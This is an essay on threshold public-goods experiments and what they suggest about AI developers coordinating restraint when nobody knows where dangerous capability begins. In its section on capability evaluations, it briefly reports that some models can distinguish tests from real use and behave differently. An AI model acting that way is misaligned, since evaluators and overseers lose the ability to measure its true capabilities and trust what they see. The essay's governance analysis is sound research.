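# Shared AI capability evaluations and uncertainty about where danger begins

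## The game and the AI problem it is compared with

In a threshold public goods game, a group gains something, or avoids a loss, only if its members' contributions total at least a set amount. Economists have studied these games for decades. Recently, many have used them to think about climate change, where the set amount represents the cut in emissions needed to avoid a tipping point. In laboratory experiments, groups tend to succeed when they know the amount and fail when they don't.

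Developers of advanced AI and the governments that oversee them may be in a similar position. All of them would lose from a catastrophe, and none of them knows the danger threshold, the level of capability beyond which severe harm becomes likely unless further safeguards are in place. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced their support. How much developers would need to slow down depends on where the danger threshold lies. Test results, forecasts and incident reports all carry some information about that, but it is unclear whether pooling them could narrow the uncertainty enough to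 change what developers and governments do.

### Free riding, and two kinds of game

A public good, such as clean air, is something that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Free riding means enjoying it while leaving others to provide it.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes an experiment in which ten players can each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 apiece. Each chip pays €0.05 to every player, including the buyer, so it returns €0.50 to the group but leaves its buyer €0.05 worse off. (The experiment also included more expensive chips and a catastrophe, set aside here.) If all ten players buy all their chips, each gains €4.00. A player who buys none while the other nine buy all theirs gains €4.50, so each player is tempted not to buy. If nobody buys, nobody gains or loses, and a player who buys ten chips alone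 loses €0.50.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the chip game's only equilibrium, nobody buys chips. Whatever the other nine do, a player who keeps the money ends up fifty cents better off than one who spends it on ten chips, so self-interested players finish with nothing although each could have had €4.00. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, an idea that *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies to labour markets and AI governance. The paper gives the standard ordering of payoffs as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect while others cooperate (€4.50 in the chip game), R is the reward for joint cooperation (€4.00), P is the punishment for joint defection (zero) and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (a loss of €0.50).

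In a coordination game, the best choice depends on what the others will do. If two people have to move a piano, each does best to lift if the other lifts, but lifting alone risks a back injury. Both lifting and both standing idle are Nash equilibria. Neither person is tempted to cheat, but each may worry that the other won't do their part. Talk can help a great deal here because someone who promises to lift, and expects the other to lift, wants to keep the promise, unlike someone who promises to buy chips.

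### The collective-risk dilemma

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the game on which many later experiments build. It is a collective-risk dilemma, a threshold game in which players who miss the target lose, or risk losing, most of what they kept. Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated it without mentioning climate in *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*. In their version, six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. The target is 120 units by the end of round ten, and a unit counts the same in whichever round it is given. Players keep whatever they did not contribute if the group reaches the target, and lose it with a probability of 90 percent if the group falls short. Nobody gets contributions back in either case.

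An equal share of the target is 20 units, half of each player's money. If all six players give 20, each keeps 20. If one gives nothing while the other five give their share, the group reaches only 100 units, and that player holds 40 units with a one-in-ten chance of keeping them, worth 4 on average. No player gains by deviating, so hitting the target is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a single player can give at most 40 units, which would be wasted without reaching 120. With a known target, the players are therefore in a coordination game. A player whose last contribution would decide the outcome should be willing to contribute up to 36 units in total rather than let the group fail.

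Groups can still miss the target. Six people can divide 120 units among themselves in many ways, and once a few players have fallen behind, the others may sensibly conclude that the target is out of reach and stop contributing. More than 65 percent of the twelve groups that Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran under these rules reached the target, and the rest came very close. The researchers also note, from earlier work, that people tend to contribute only when they think the risk of disaster is high.

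### Known, uncertain and ambiguous thresholds

That arithmetic depends on players knowing that the threshold is 120. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) withheld that number in two different ways. Their game was close to the 2008 one, with €40 per player and ten rounds, but a group that fell short was certain to lose 90 percent of its remaining money.

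Some of their groups knew that the target was €120. Others faced threshold uncertainty, meaning that they knew the odds but not the target. There were thirteen possible values, from €0 to €240 in steps of €20. The experimenters put four balls for each value into a bag, and a volunteer drew one after play had ended. A third set of groups faced threshold ambiguity, meaning that they knew neither the target nor the odds. For these groups, a student who was alone in another room and unaware of the purpose spread 52 balls over the thirteen values in any pattern that came to mind. The experimenters did not know the pattern either.

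Free riding returns when the target is uncertain. When everyone knows the target and the group is exactly on course for it, a player who holds back €20 destroys the whole benefit. With thirteen equally likely targets, holding back €20 lowers the group's chance of success by only one in thirteen, and the player keeps the €20 if the group still succeeds. Barrett and Dannenberg say that a known threshold makes a coordination game, and that uncertainty about its location can turn that game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Their later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), derives the width of uncertainty above which avoiding catastrophe stops being an equilibrium.

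AI developers seem closer to the students who played under ambiguity, because people who work on AI risk disagree about where danger begins and about the odds that it begins at any given point.

### From contributions to restraint

To carry the game over to AI, one has to say what the target is and what counts as paying towards it. Barrett and Dannenberg express the climate threshold as the amount by which countries must cut emissions below what they would otherwise emit. The same step works here. Suppose that unrestrained development would take AI to capability B by some date, and that danger begins at capability K. The restraint required is

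R = B − K

and if B is no higher than K, developers need no restraint at all. Say that B is 100 on some scale and that K lies between 60 and 80. Then R lies between 20 and 40. The uncertainty about K has passed into R undiminished, and a group that wants to be sure of safety has to plan for 40. If B is uncertain as well, and could be anything from 90 to 110, R could be anything from 10 to 50.

The scale is fictional. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that nobody has a measure of AI capability on which each unit always means the same improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of heat. The subtraction is therefore useful for tracking which uncertainty affects which, but a benchmark can't be expected to give a value of R. The comparison also assumes that a danger threshold exists, which some researchers dispute. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap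 in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, writes that AI harms often lack clear boundaries and that thresholds for them can be arbitrary. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analyse collective risks that may fall along many kinds of curve as contributions rise.

Mengesha nevertheless draws an explicit parallel with the climate experiments, saying they show that cooperation collapses when players are unsure of either the location of a threshold or the consequences of crossing it. The claim about consequences doesn't match Barrett and Dannenberg's results. Their groups cooperated well without knowing how large the loss would be, but failed when they didn't know where it began. If the parallel holds, arguments about exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be matter less for cooperation than arguments about K, at least among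 parties who agree that it would be very bad.

In the AI case, contributions are delay, safeguards and forgone capability. Delay lowers the capability that developers reach by a given date. Safeguards raise K, because a well-protected model can be more capable before it becomes dangerous. A developer forgoes capability when it decides not to build or release something it could have sold. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the contribution is delay. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, and a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g that lies strictly between those limits. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leading firm pauses at a distance D above the threshold, the threshold takes time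 D/g to reach it, and the rival may gain ground during that time. Both firms can always see the threshold, so the model isolates the motive to race from the problems that uncertainty about the threshold adds.

In the laboratory games, contributions to a common account add up, so a generous player can make up for a mean one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on whichever firm is ahead, so restraint by the firm behind does not offset a leader that keeps going. Companies have made much the same point about their own safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's position that its measures reduce risk for society only if other organisations provide similar protection. In this respect AI is probably a harder problem than the 2008 game, because a leading firm that keeps going can undo everyone else's effort.

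In recent models, the race is usually a prisoner's dilemma only under some conditions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium among the strategies they focus on if the risk of disaster is low enough, and it is not an equilibrium if the risk is high enough. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the problem is one of coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches similar conclusions for two states pursuing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If both fear being overtaken more than they fear catastrophe, they race. If both would prefer a joint pause but each dreads being the only one to stop, they face the same coordination problem as the piano movers. A shared fear of catastrophe can therefore, in principle, help AI developers coordinate, as the known target helps players in the laboratory, but the games suggest that it does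 so less reliably when nobody knows where the catastrophe starts.

### Where danger begins and where a model stands

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 defines them as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025). These developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The relevant ones here test for abilities that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulated core of a biological attack, with and without the model, to measure how much the model helps.

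Such a test helps show how capable a given model is, but it may not show where danger begins. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 1 percent succeed and that each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. A test then shows that a new model doubles the success rate. If the number of attempts stays the same, expected harm rises to $200 million. If the model also attracts more attackers and attempts rise tenfold, expected harm rises to $2 billion. The test result is the same in both cases, so the danger threshold also depends on conditions in the world into which the developer releases the model.

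SB 53 has the same gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. But it leaves large developers to define which capabilities could pose such a risk.

A model's own position is uncertain for other reasons. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains that a model may fail a test and then succeed with better prompting or extra tools, or pass because it has memorised similar tasks. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). When models score near the top of every available test, the scores no longer establish an upper limit on what they can do. *We're actually running out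 of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes this problem as growing worse in early 2026.

An if-then commitment, a promise to take stated measures if a model turns out to have a stated capability, depends on both unknowns. In the Carnegie Endowment paper's example, the developer of a model that could guide a malicious user through making a weapon of mass destruction should not deploy or even store the model without strong protection against misuse and theft. Writing such a promise requires a guess about where danger begins, and someone then has to find out how capable the model is to keep it. Suppose a developer promises to stop and add safeguards at capability 60. If danger begins at 50, models between 50 and 60 will be dangerous without triggering the promise, even if the test is perfect. If danger begins at 70, the promise is prudent, but a model whose true capability is 75 will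 still get through if the test scores it at 55.

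## Why cooperation depends on how narrowly the threshold is known

Tests of AI models are unlikely to locate the danger threshold exactly, so it matters how much uncertainty a group can tolerate before cooperation breaks down. In 2014 Barrett and Dannenberg worked out this limit for their chip game and then tested it in the laboratory.

### The dividing line

The full game adds a catastrophe and a second kind of chip to the version in the previous section. Besides the ten cheap chips at €0.10, each player can buy ten expensive chips at €1.00, which also pay €0.05 to everyone. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15. Cheap chips alone can't prevent this, because there are only 100 of them and the threshold is always higher. In climate terms, the cheap chips are ordinary emission cuts and the expensive ones are machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air.

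An expensive chip costs cB, any chip returns b to each player, and catastrophe causes a loss of X. The players know that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from Qmin to Qmax, a range of width W. If the group buys fewer than Qmin chips, catastrophe is certain, and if it buys Qmax, it is safe. In between, each extra chip raises the chance of safety by 1/W, which is five percentage points when the range is 20 chips wide.

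To the player who buys it, that reduction in risk is worth X/W on average. The chip also returns b and costs cB, so buying it pays if

X/W + b ≥ cB

which is the same as

X ≥ (cB − b) × W

and, solving for the width,

W ≤ X/(cB − b)

The right-hand side is the widest range for which buying is worthwhile, here 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. A threshold range of 145 to 155 should therefore be narrow enough for cooperation, while 140 to 160 should be too wide.

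The break is abrupt because every chip inside the range removes the same amount of risk. If one expensive chip is worth buying, so is every further one up to Qmax. Past Qmax there is no risk left to remove, and another expensive chip would cost its buyer €0.95. Inside the dividing line, it is therefore a Nash equilibrium for everyone to buy an equal share of Qmax.

Outside the line, that arrangement breaks down. With a range of 140 to 160, the group is safe if all ten players buy 16 chips each. But a player who cuts back to the ten cheap chips saves €6.00 and gives up only €0.30 in returns. The group's total falls to 154, which creates a 30 percent risk of losing €15, or an average loss of €4.50, so the player still comes out €1.20 ahead. The others can make the same calculation. Once four players have cut back, the total is 136, catastrophe is certain, and even a cheap chip is no longer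 worth its price to the buyer.

The group would still do best by paying for complete safety. Even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, going from 100 chips to 200 costs each player €10.00 and returns €5.00, so a net €5.00 buys protection against a €15 loss. But each buyer ignores the benefit a chip brings to the other nine players. A narrow range doesn't guarantee success either, because buying nothing is an equilibrium whether the range is narrow or wide, just as giving nothing was in the 2008 game.

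### The experiment on either side of the line

Barrett and Dannenberg tested five ranges, all centred on 150 chips, with 500 students in Magdeburg, split into ten groups of ten for each range. The groups for the known threshold and the widest range came from their 2012 experiment. Each player first proposed a group target and pledged their own contribution, neither of which was binding. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges before choosing how many chips to buy. The students practised five times in changing groups and then played once for money. A computerised spinning wheel then picked the threshold.

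| Threshold | Value to the buyer of the risk one chip removes | Average chips bought by a group | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | up to €15.00 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
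| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had a 30 to 80 percent chance of escape. This is impressive because 155 chips don't divide evenly among ten people, so some players had to buy more than others. At 140 to 160, no group reached even the bottom of the range, and the best bought 139 chips. At 100 to 200, a single group managed a 7 percent chance of escape.

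Doubling the width from 10 chips to 20 cut the average contribution by 36 chips, while the next ten chips of width cut it by fewer than five. The theory predicts this pattern. The experiment tested too few ranges to show that behaviour changes at 15.8 rather than at 12 or 18, but it does show that the change falls between 10 and 20. The theory is less accurate for ranges wider than 15.8, where it predicts that players will buy nothing. Many bought just their ten cheap chips, apparently as a compromise between the group's interest and their own.

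These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a little more information will help. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 would be a major achievement for most research programmes. In the laboratory, players with the narrower range contributed almost 50% more chips, but this saved nobody because the total still fell short of the threshold.

Players also used pledges differently when the threshold was uncertain. The average proposal rose from 152 chips with a known threshold to 166 with the widest range, 100 to 200, while actual contributions fell by half. In a questionnaire afterwards, 71 percent of players with the known threshold said they pledged mainly to signal what they would do or to create trust. With the widest range, 66 percent said they pledged mainly to get others to contribute. Players felt most betrayed just outside the dividing line, when the range was 140 to 160,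 and 30 percent of them felt very much let down. Only 16 percent did with the widest range, probably because they had expected little. Public promises by AI developers may likewise deserve suspicion when the developers know little about where danger begins.

### What else moves the line

In the AI comparison, W is the width of the range for R, the amount of restraint required. In the earlier example, uncertainty about unrestrained development doubled that width. Better capability forecasts could therefore narrow the range even if nobody learned anything new about danger.

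The formula also implies that parties can cooperate without better information, for example if the loss is larger. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 158 chips, and even a threshold known only to lie between 100 and 200 would fall inside it. X is the loss as the party making the decision sees it, so the dividing line for AI could be very high if that party expects a catastrophe to kill everyone. But a company whose leaders think catastrophe unlikely at any level of capability, or who care mostly about the next few years, may be acting on a much smaller X. Barrett and Dannenberg used the same loss throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would shift behaviour as the formula implies.

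Cheaper contributions also allow cooperation to survive a wider range of uncertainty, which is a reason to do research that lowers the cost of safeguards. Penalties can have the same effect. When the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after its return and removes risk worth €0.15, so a fine of €0.80 for each chip withheld would close the gap. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement when uncertainty is large. They give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out.

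Cooperation depends on the shape of the uncertainty as well as its width. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, points out that conditions are unusually favourable to cooperation when the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere within a fixed range, because the last contribution needed to reach safety then removes as much risk as the first. Under most other distributions the odds tail off, so the final contributions reduce risk very little and self-interested players stop before reaching safety.

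Knowing that some thresholds are more likely than others can also help. Suppose the threshold lies between 140 and 160 but is most likely to be 150, with the odds falling in a straight line to zero at both ends. By the same arithmetic as before, players could settle at about 154 chips and accept a risk of catastrophe of around one in five. That is far from safe, but much better than certain catastrophe. Information about AI might therefore be useful even if it rules out no values, as long as it shows that the threshold is probably in a fairly small part of the range.

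### Why the size of the loss matters less

Unlike uncertainty about the threshold, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. In the 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg told ten groups that the threshold was 150 chips but that the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, with all values equally likely. All ten groups avoided catastrophe. They bought 155.5 chips on average, slightly more than the groups that knew the loss would be €15.

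These groups still knew that a single missing chip could trigger the whole loss. If players judge a gamble by its average payoff, a loss averaging €15 deters them as much as a certain loss of €15. A known threshold deters so strongly that, Barrett jokes, the world could solve its climate problem by building a doomsday machine set to go off at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases.

Uncertainty about the loss didn't help groups that were also unsure of the threshold. When both were uncertain, groups bought about 80 chips on average. Seven of the ten groups made catastrophe certain, and the other three reduced its probability only to 91, 86 and 80 percent.

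The 2012 experiment was a fairly mild test of whether the size of the loss matters, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was more than twice the €4.75 a player kept by holding back all five of their expensive chips. No player could hope that the catastrophe would be harmless. Some people do hope for that with AI, or think there is no catastrophe to avoid, and for them the expected loss may be too small to deter them.

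### When nobody knows the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players always knew the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues designed their experiment with the bag of balls to test what happens when players don't know the odds. They ran ten groups of six with a known target of €120, ten with known odds and ten with unknown odds. Average contributions were €121.2, €101.4 and €83.0 respectively. All ten groups with the known target reached €120, compared with two of those with known odds and none of those with unknown odds.

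Groups that knew the odds contributed about the right amount on average, although individual groups ranged from €58 to €122. Such a group does best on average by contributing €100, which gives it a 46 percent chance of success. Beyond that point, the players have too little money left to justify contributing more to protect it. Purely selfish players would have stopped at €40 or less.

Groups with unknown odds did worse, and their totals varied more, from €26 to €118. The gap began partly in the first round, when 80 percent of the groups in the other two conditions gave at least €12, compared with half of those with unknown odds. Groups that started low tended to stay low. The group that finished with €26 gave €6 in the first round, and the one that finished with €118 gave €14. Many people will contribute if others do but hate to be exploited. With unknown odds, 40 percent of players said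 they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 25 percent with known odds and 3 percent with a known target.

It is less clear why unknown odds should make people more hesitant. One possible reason is that people generally dislike gambles with unknown odds. Another may be that players who know the odds can all do the same calculation and arrive at similar targets, whereas players who don't must each guess, and then guess what the others have guessed. The groups' proposed targets fit the second explanation. Groups that proposed higher targets tended to give more when the odds were known, although the link was weak, and the researchers found no reliable link when the odds were unknown.

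The extra harm from unknown odds is not firmly established. After adjusting for differences in first-round contributions and proposals, the researchers put the gap between known and unknown odds at about €11, which could be due to chance with only ten groups on each side. That adjustment may go too far, since unknown odds probably do some of their harm by making groups hesitant in the first round. There is much stronger evidence that not knowing the target does harm, whether or not the odds are known.

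*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, concludes that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none. *Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems*, by Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, reports that thresholds raised contributions in a laboratory experiment with 624 people, and that the prospect of a loss for missing the threshold raised them further. Persuading AI developers that a danger threshold exists might therefore help them cooperate even before anyone can say much about where it is.

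### Experiments in which uncertainty did less harm

Other researchers have found that uncertainty can be harmless or even useful. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, studied groups of five in which each player had one token to keep or spend. If enough players spent theirs, everyone received a prize worth either three or six tokens. A self-interested player should spend if the chance that their token decides the outcome is at least one divided by the prize's value in tokens.

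When everyone knows that three tokens are needed, three of the five players spend theirs and the other two have no reason to. If the number needed is instead equally likely to be anything from one to five, each token has a one-in-five chance of being decisive, whatever the other players do. A prize worth six tokens justifies spending one at any chance above one in six, so all five players should spend. If the prize is worth only three tokens, the chance would have to be above one in three, so nobody should. Uncertainty raises contributions to a valuable prize because no player can be sure that their token is unneeded.

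This result fits Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line on a smaller scale, though it appears to contradict them. As long as the range contains no more equally likely values than the prize is worth in tokens, more uncertainty calls for more effort. Barrett and Dannenberg's model likewise predicts that groups will buy 155 chips when the threshold lies between 145 and 155, compared with 150 when the threshold is known. Their groups did buy slightly more under that uncertainty, though the difference could easily be chance.

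The students in McBride's experiment followed the theory only loosely. With the larger prize, the theory predicts that three of the five players will spend their token when the threshold is known, and that all five will when it could be anything from one to five. From the eighth round on, the averages were 3.43 and 3.56. With the smaller prize, the theory predicts a fall from three to zero, but the average fell only from 2.67 to 2.30. McBride changed the range partway through seven sessions, and contributions moved in the predicted direction in four of them.

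McBride also asked players what they expected the others to do, and used the answers to estimate how likely each player thought it was that their token would be decisive. Players spent their tokens more often as this likelihood rose, but the increase was gradual, with no jump at the point where spending became worthwhile. The break in Barrett and Dannenberg's results may have been sharper because their players could exchange proposals and pledges, which helped them agree on a target when the threshold was known narrowly enough. McBride's players could not do this.

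*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) challenges this more directly. The study repeated much of Barrett and Dannenberg's design with students in Vienna. With a known threshold of 150 chips, six of ten groups succeeded. Groups facing a threshold between 140 and 160 had an average chance of success of 74 percent, and those facing one between 100 and 200 had 50 percent. The study found no statistically significant effect of uncertainty.

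Different chip prices explain part of the disagreement. The more expensive chips cost €0.50 in Vienna, half as much as in Magdeburg, which moves the dividing line to 15/(0.50 − 0.05), or about 33 chips. A range from 140 to 160 is 20 chips wide, which is above the line in Magdeburg but below it in Vienna, so the 2014 model predicts the Vienna groups' success at that range.

The widest range is harder to explain, because 100 chips is far outside the line in both experiments. Cheating was less tempting in Vienna, where a player who held back all ten expensive chips while everyone else bought 20 gained €3.00 on average, compared with €8.00 in Magdeburg. Carlsson and colleagues emphasise that their players largely kept their pledges. They suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's five practice rounds may have taught students that others break theirs, whereas the Vienna students had no practice rounds.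 They admit that it isn't clear why such a small change should matter so much. A wide range doesn't make every group fail, and the collapse in Magdeburg may have depended on expensive contributions and on players who had learned not to trust one another.

In the same study, Carlsson and colleagues ran a second version of the game, which economists call a weakest-link game. The group was safe only if every player reached the threshold, so generous players could not make up for stingy ones. The threshold was exactly 15 chips, somewhere between 14 and 16, or somewhere between 10 and 20. Nine of ten groups succeeded when they knew the number. The average chance of success fell to 46 percent with the narrow range and 15 percent with the wide one.

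In theory, groups could still have cooperated with the wide range, because each player's contribution matters so much in a weakest-link game that cooperation remains an equilibrium. Average contributions did not fall significantly either. The failures came from a few players. Five percent contributed nothing when the threshold was between 10 and 20, which is enough to ruin about 40 percent of ten-player groups. Talk helped but couldn't make up for the uncertainty. Exchanging proposals and pledges raised the success rate from 30 percent to 90 percent when the threshold was known, but with the wide range it raised the average chance of success only from 2 percent to 15 percent.

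Restraint among AI developers resembles this second game more than the first if, as the previous section argued, one leading firm that keeps going can undo everyone else's effort. The reassuring half of the Vienna experiment may then be less relevant. AI has the advantage of fewer leading developers than the experiment had players. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of contributing nothing, at least one of three would do so about 14 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for ten. But this assumes that developers decide independently, and one that sees a rival press ahead may well do the same.

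## What early-warning signals do in experiments

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, each group faced the same range of possible thresholds throughout the game. Outside the laboratory, people may learn more about a danger as they approach it. An early-warning signal is information that arrives during play and narrows or moves the range in which the threshold lies. It could lead a group that is contributing too little to contribute enough, but the players may have stopped trusting one another by the time it arrives. Mark Hurlstone, Ben White and Ben Newell have run two experiments on whether such signals help.

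### A surprise halfway through the game

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reported the first experiment, which involved 240 people from the University of Western Australia campus. They played almost the same game as Dannenberg and colleagues' players. Each person had $40, groups of six played ten rounds, and groups that fell short took a 90 percent loss. Before rounds 1 and 6, players proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

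Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty began the game knowing only that it was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $0 to $240. Ten of those groups learned nothing more. Just before round 6, another ten learned from a message on the screen that the threshold now lay between $84 and $156, and the last ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132. Nobody had known that a message might come.

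| What the group knew about the threshold | Average contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

Groups that received the narrow warning contributed sharply more in round 6, then gradually less. Over the last five rounds they gave significantly more than the groups with no warning, and slightly more than the groups that had known the threshold all along. Contributions tailed off in the groups with no warning. The wide warning prevented this decline but produced no significant increase.

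The evidence that the narrow warning helped groups reach $120 is weaker. The share that did so rose from 30 to 70 percent, but with ten groups per condition, that is a difference of four groups. If the warning had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 18 percent of the time. An experiment would need nearly thirty groups per condition to reliably detect a true difference of that size. The researchers point out that ten groups per condition is normal in this field, which is a reason for caution about the whole literature.

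### What a contribution buys

Counting the groups that gave $120 puts all four conditions on the same footing, but it hides the odds that the players faced. When every value in a range is equally likely, a group whose total lies inside the range has a chance of success of

(Q − Qmin)/(Qmax − Qmin)

where Q is the total, and Qmin and Qmax are the ends of the range. Suppose a group gives $124 after the narrow warning. Its chance is (124 − 108)/(132 − 108), which is 16/24, or 67 percent.

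With no warning, a group that gives $100 has a 42 percent chance of success, because the threshold may be very low. After the narrow warning, a group that gives $100 is certain to fail. This explains why groups with the wide warning gave $8 more than groups with no warning but had a slightly lower chance of success. It also means that the rise from 42 to 61 percent understates the benefit of the narrow warning. If the threshold had been between $108 and $132 for the groups with no warning too, a group giving their average of $101.40 would have had no chance of success.

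Complete safety after the narrow warning cost $132, or $22 per player, only $2 more than an equal share of $120. Two of the ten groups paid it. Self-interest may explain why the others didn't. When the total is about $125, each player has about $19 left. Another dollar raises the chance of success by 1/24, or about four percentage points. Success saves 90 percent of the $19, so contributing the dollar gains the player roughly 72 cents on average. Keeping it is worth about the same, because there is a 30 percent chance of losing most of it. Beyond that total, a player who contributes more loses money on average. In the researchers' model, self-interested players stop contributing when the total reaches about $125 after the narrow warning and $99 after the wide one.

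The average of $124.20 matches the model almost exactly, but this may be partly luck. The same model predicts that groups with no warning will give about $11, but they gave $101.40. Average proposals stayed close to $120 in every condition, so players may have aimed for the middle of the range, and those who got the narrow warning may have decided that the middle was worth reaching. Either way, they accepted a large risk, since a group that gives exactly $120 after the warning still has a 50 percent chance of disaster.

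### When danger is closer than expected

The warnings in the 2025 experiment were fairly favorable, because they left the middle of the range at $120 and players could keep their existing target. Research may instead show that danger is closer than people thought. In the AI comparison, this would mean that K, the capability at which danger begins, is lower than expected, so R, the restraint required, is larger.

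In 2026 the same researchers, Hurlstone, White and Newell, tested a warning of this kind with 750 people from an online panel in Britain, as they describe in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Participants played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each, under otherwise similar rules, and there were 25 groups in each of six conditions. Two conditions had a low threshold, either exactly 100 tokens or somewhere between 50 and 150. Two had a high one, either exactly 150 or somewhere between 100 and 200. In the last two, groups began with the range from 50 to 150. Before round 6, groups in one of these conditions learned that the threshold lay between 135 and 165, and groups in the other learned that it lay between 145 and 155.

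| What the group knew about the threshold | Median contribution | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 64% |
| 100 to 200 throughout | 142 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 140 | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 148 | 36% |

Both warnings raised contributions substantially. Groups that received a warning had been aiming for about 100 tokens, and they caught up with groups that had faced the high, uncertain threshold from the start. The median contribution was 114 tokens in groups that faced the range from 50 to 150 throughout, according to the supplement by Hurlstone and colleagues.

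Nine of the 25 groups (36 percent) reached 150 tokens after the more precise warning, compared with seven of the 25 that had faced a range of 100 to 200 all along. The difference is not statistically significant and could easily be chance, but 25 groups per condition are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

Groups had little room to make up lost ground, since five players could give at most 100 tokens between them in the last five rounds. But lack of time can't fully explain the failures, because 36 percent of the groups that knew from the beginning that the threshold was 150 also missed it. With a threshold that high, players have less to protect. Giving an equal share of 30 tokens leaves each player with 10, while someone who gives nothing to a group that fails still keeps 4. With a threshold of 100, an equal share leaves each player with 20, and all 25 groups that knew the threshold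 was 100 reached it. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that certainty may not be enough when the required contribution is high. If avoiding an AI catastrophe meant giving up most of what developers hope to gain, some might refuse even if they knew exactly where danger began.

The warnings may have helped groups reach the threshold they had originally expected. Among groups that faced a threshold range of 50 to 150 throughout, 80 percent gave at least 100 tokens. Nearly all the groups with the moderately precise warning did so, as did every group with the more precise one, although that last difference is on the edge of statistical significance. The researchers draw a hopeful parallel with climate policy, where countries that learn the danger lies near 1.5°C might at least stay below 2°C. This is a benefit if damage increases in steps or if the warning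 turns out too pessimistic. If there is a single threshold and it really is at 150, a group that stops at 120 has given more than before and still loses.

One result from 2026 goes against most earlier work. With the low threshold, groups contributed no less when the threshold was uncertain than when it was known. The median contribution was 114 tokens when the threshold was somewhere between 50 and 150, and 108 when it was known to be 100. The researchers attribute this to their range being narrower than those in earlier experiments of this type, which ran from zero to everything the players had.

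### What "within 10 percent" means

According to *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, Lancaster University's summary of the first experiment, a warning has to narrow the uncertainty to within about 10 percent of the true threshold, as a rule of thumb, before cooperation improves meaningfully. Hurlstone and colleagues repeat the figure in their account of the second experiment. The 10 percent doesn't mean the same thing in each experiment, though such a target might be convenient for people who design tests of AI models.

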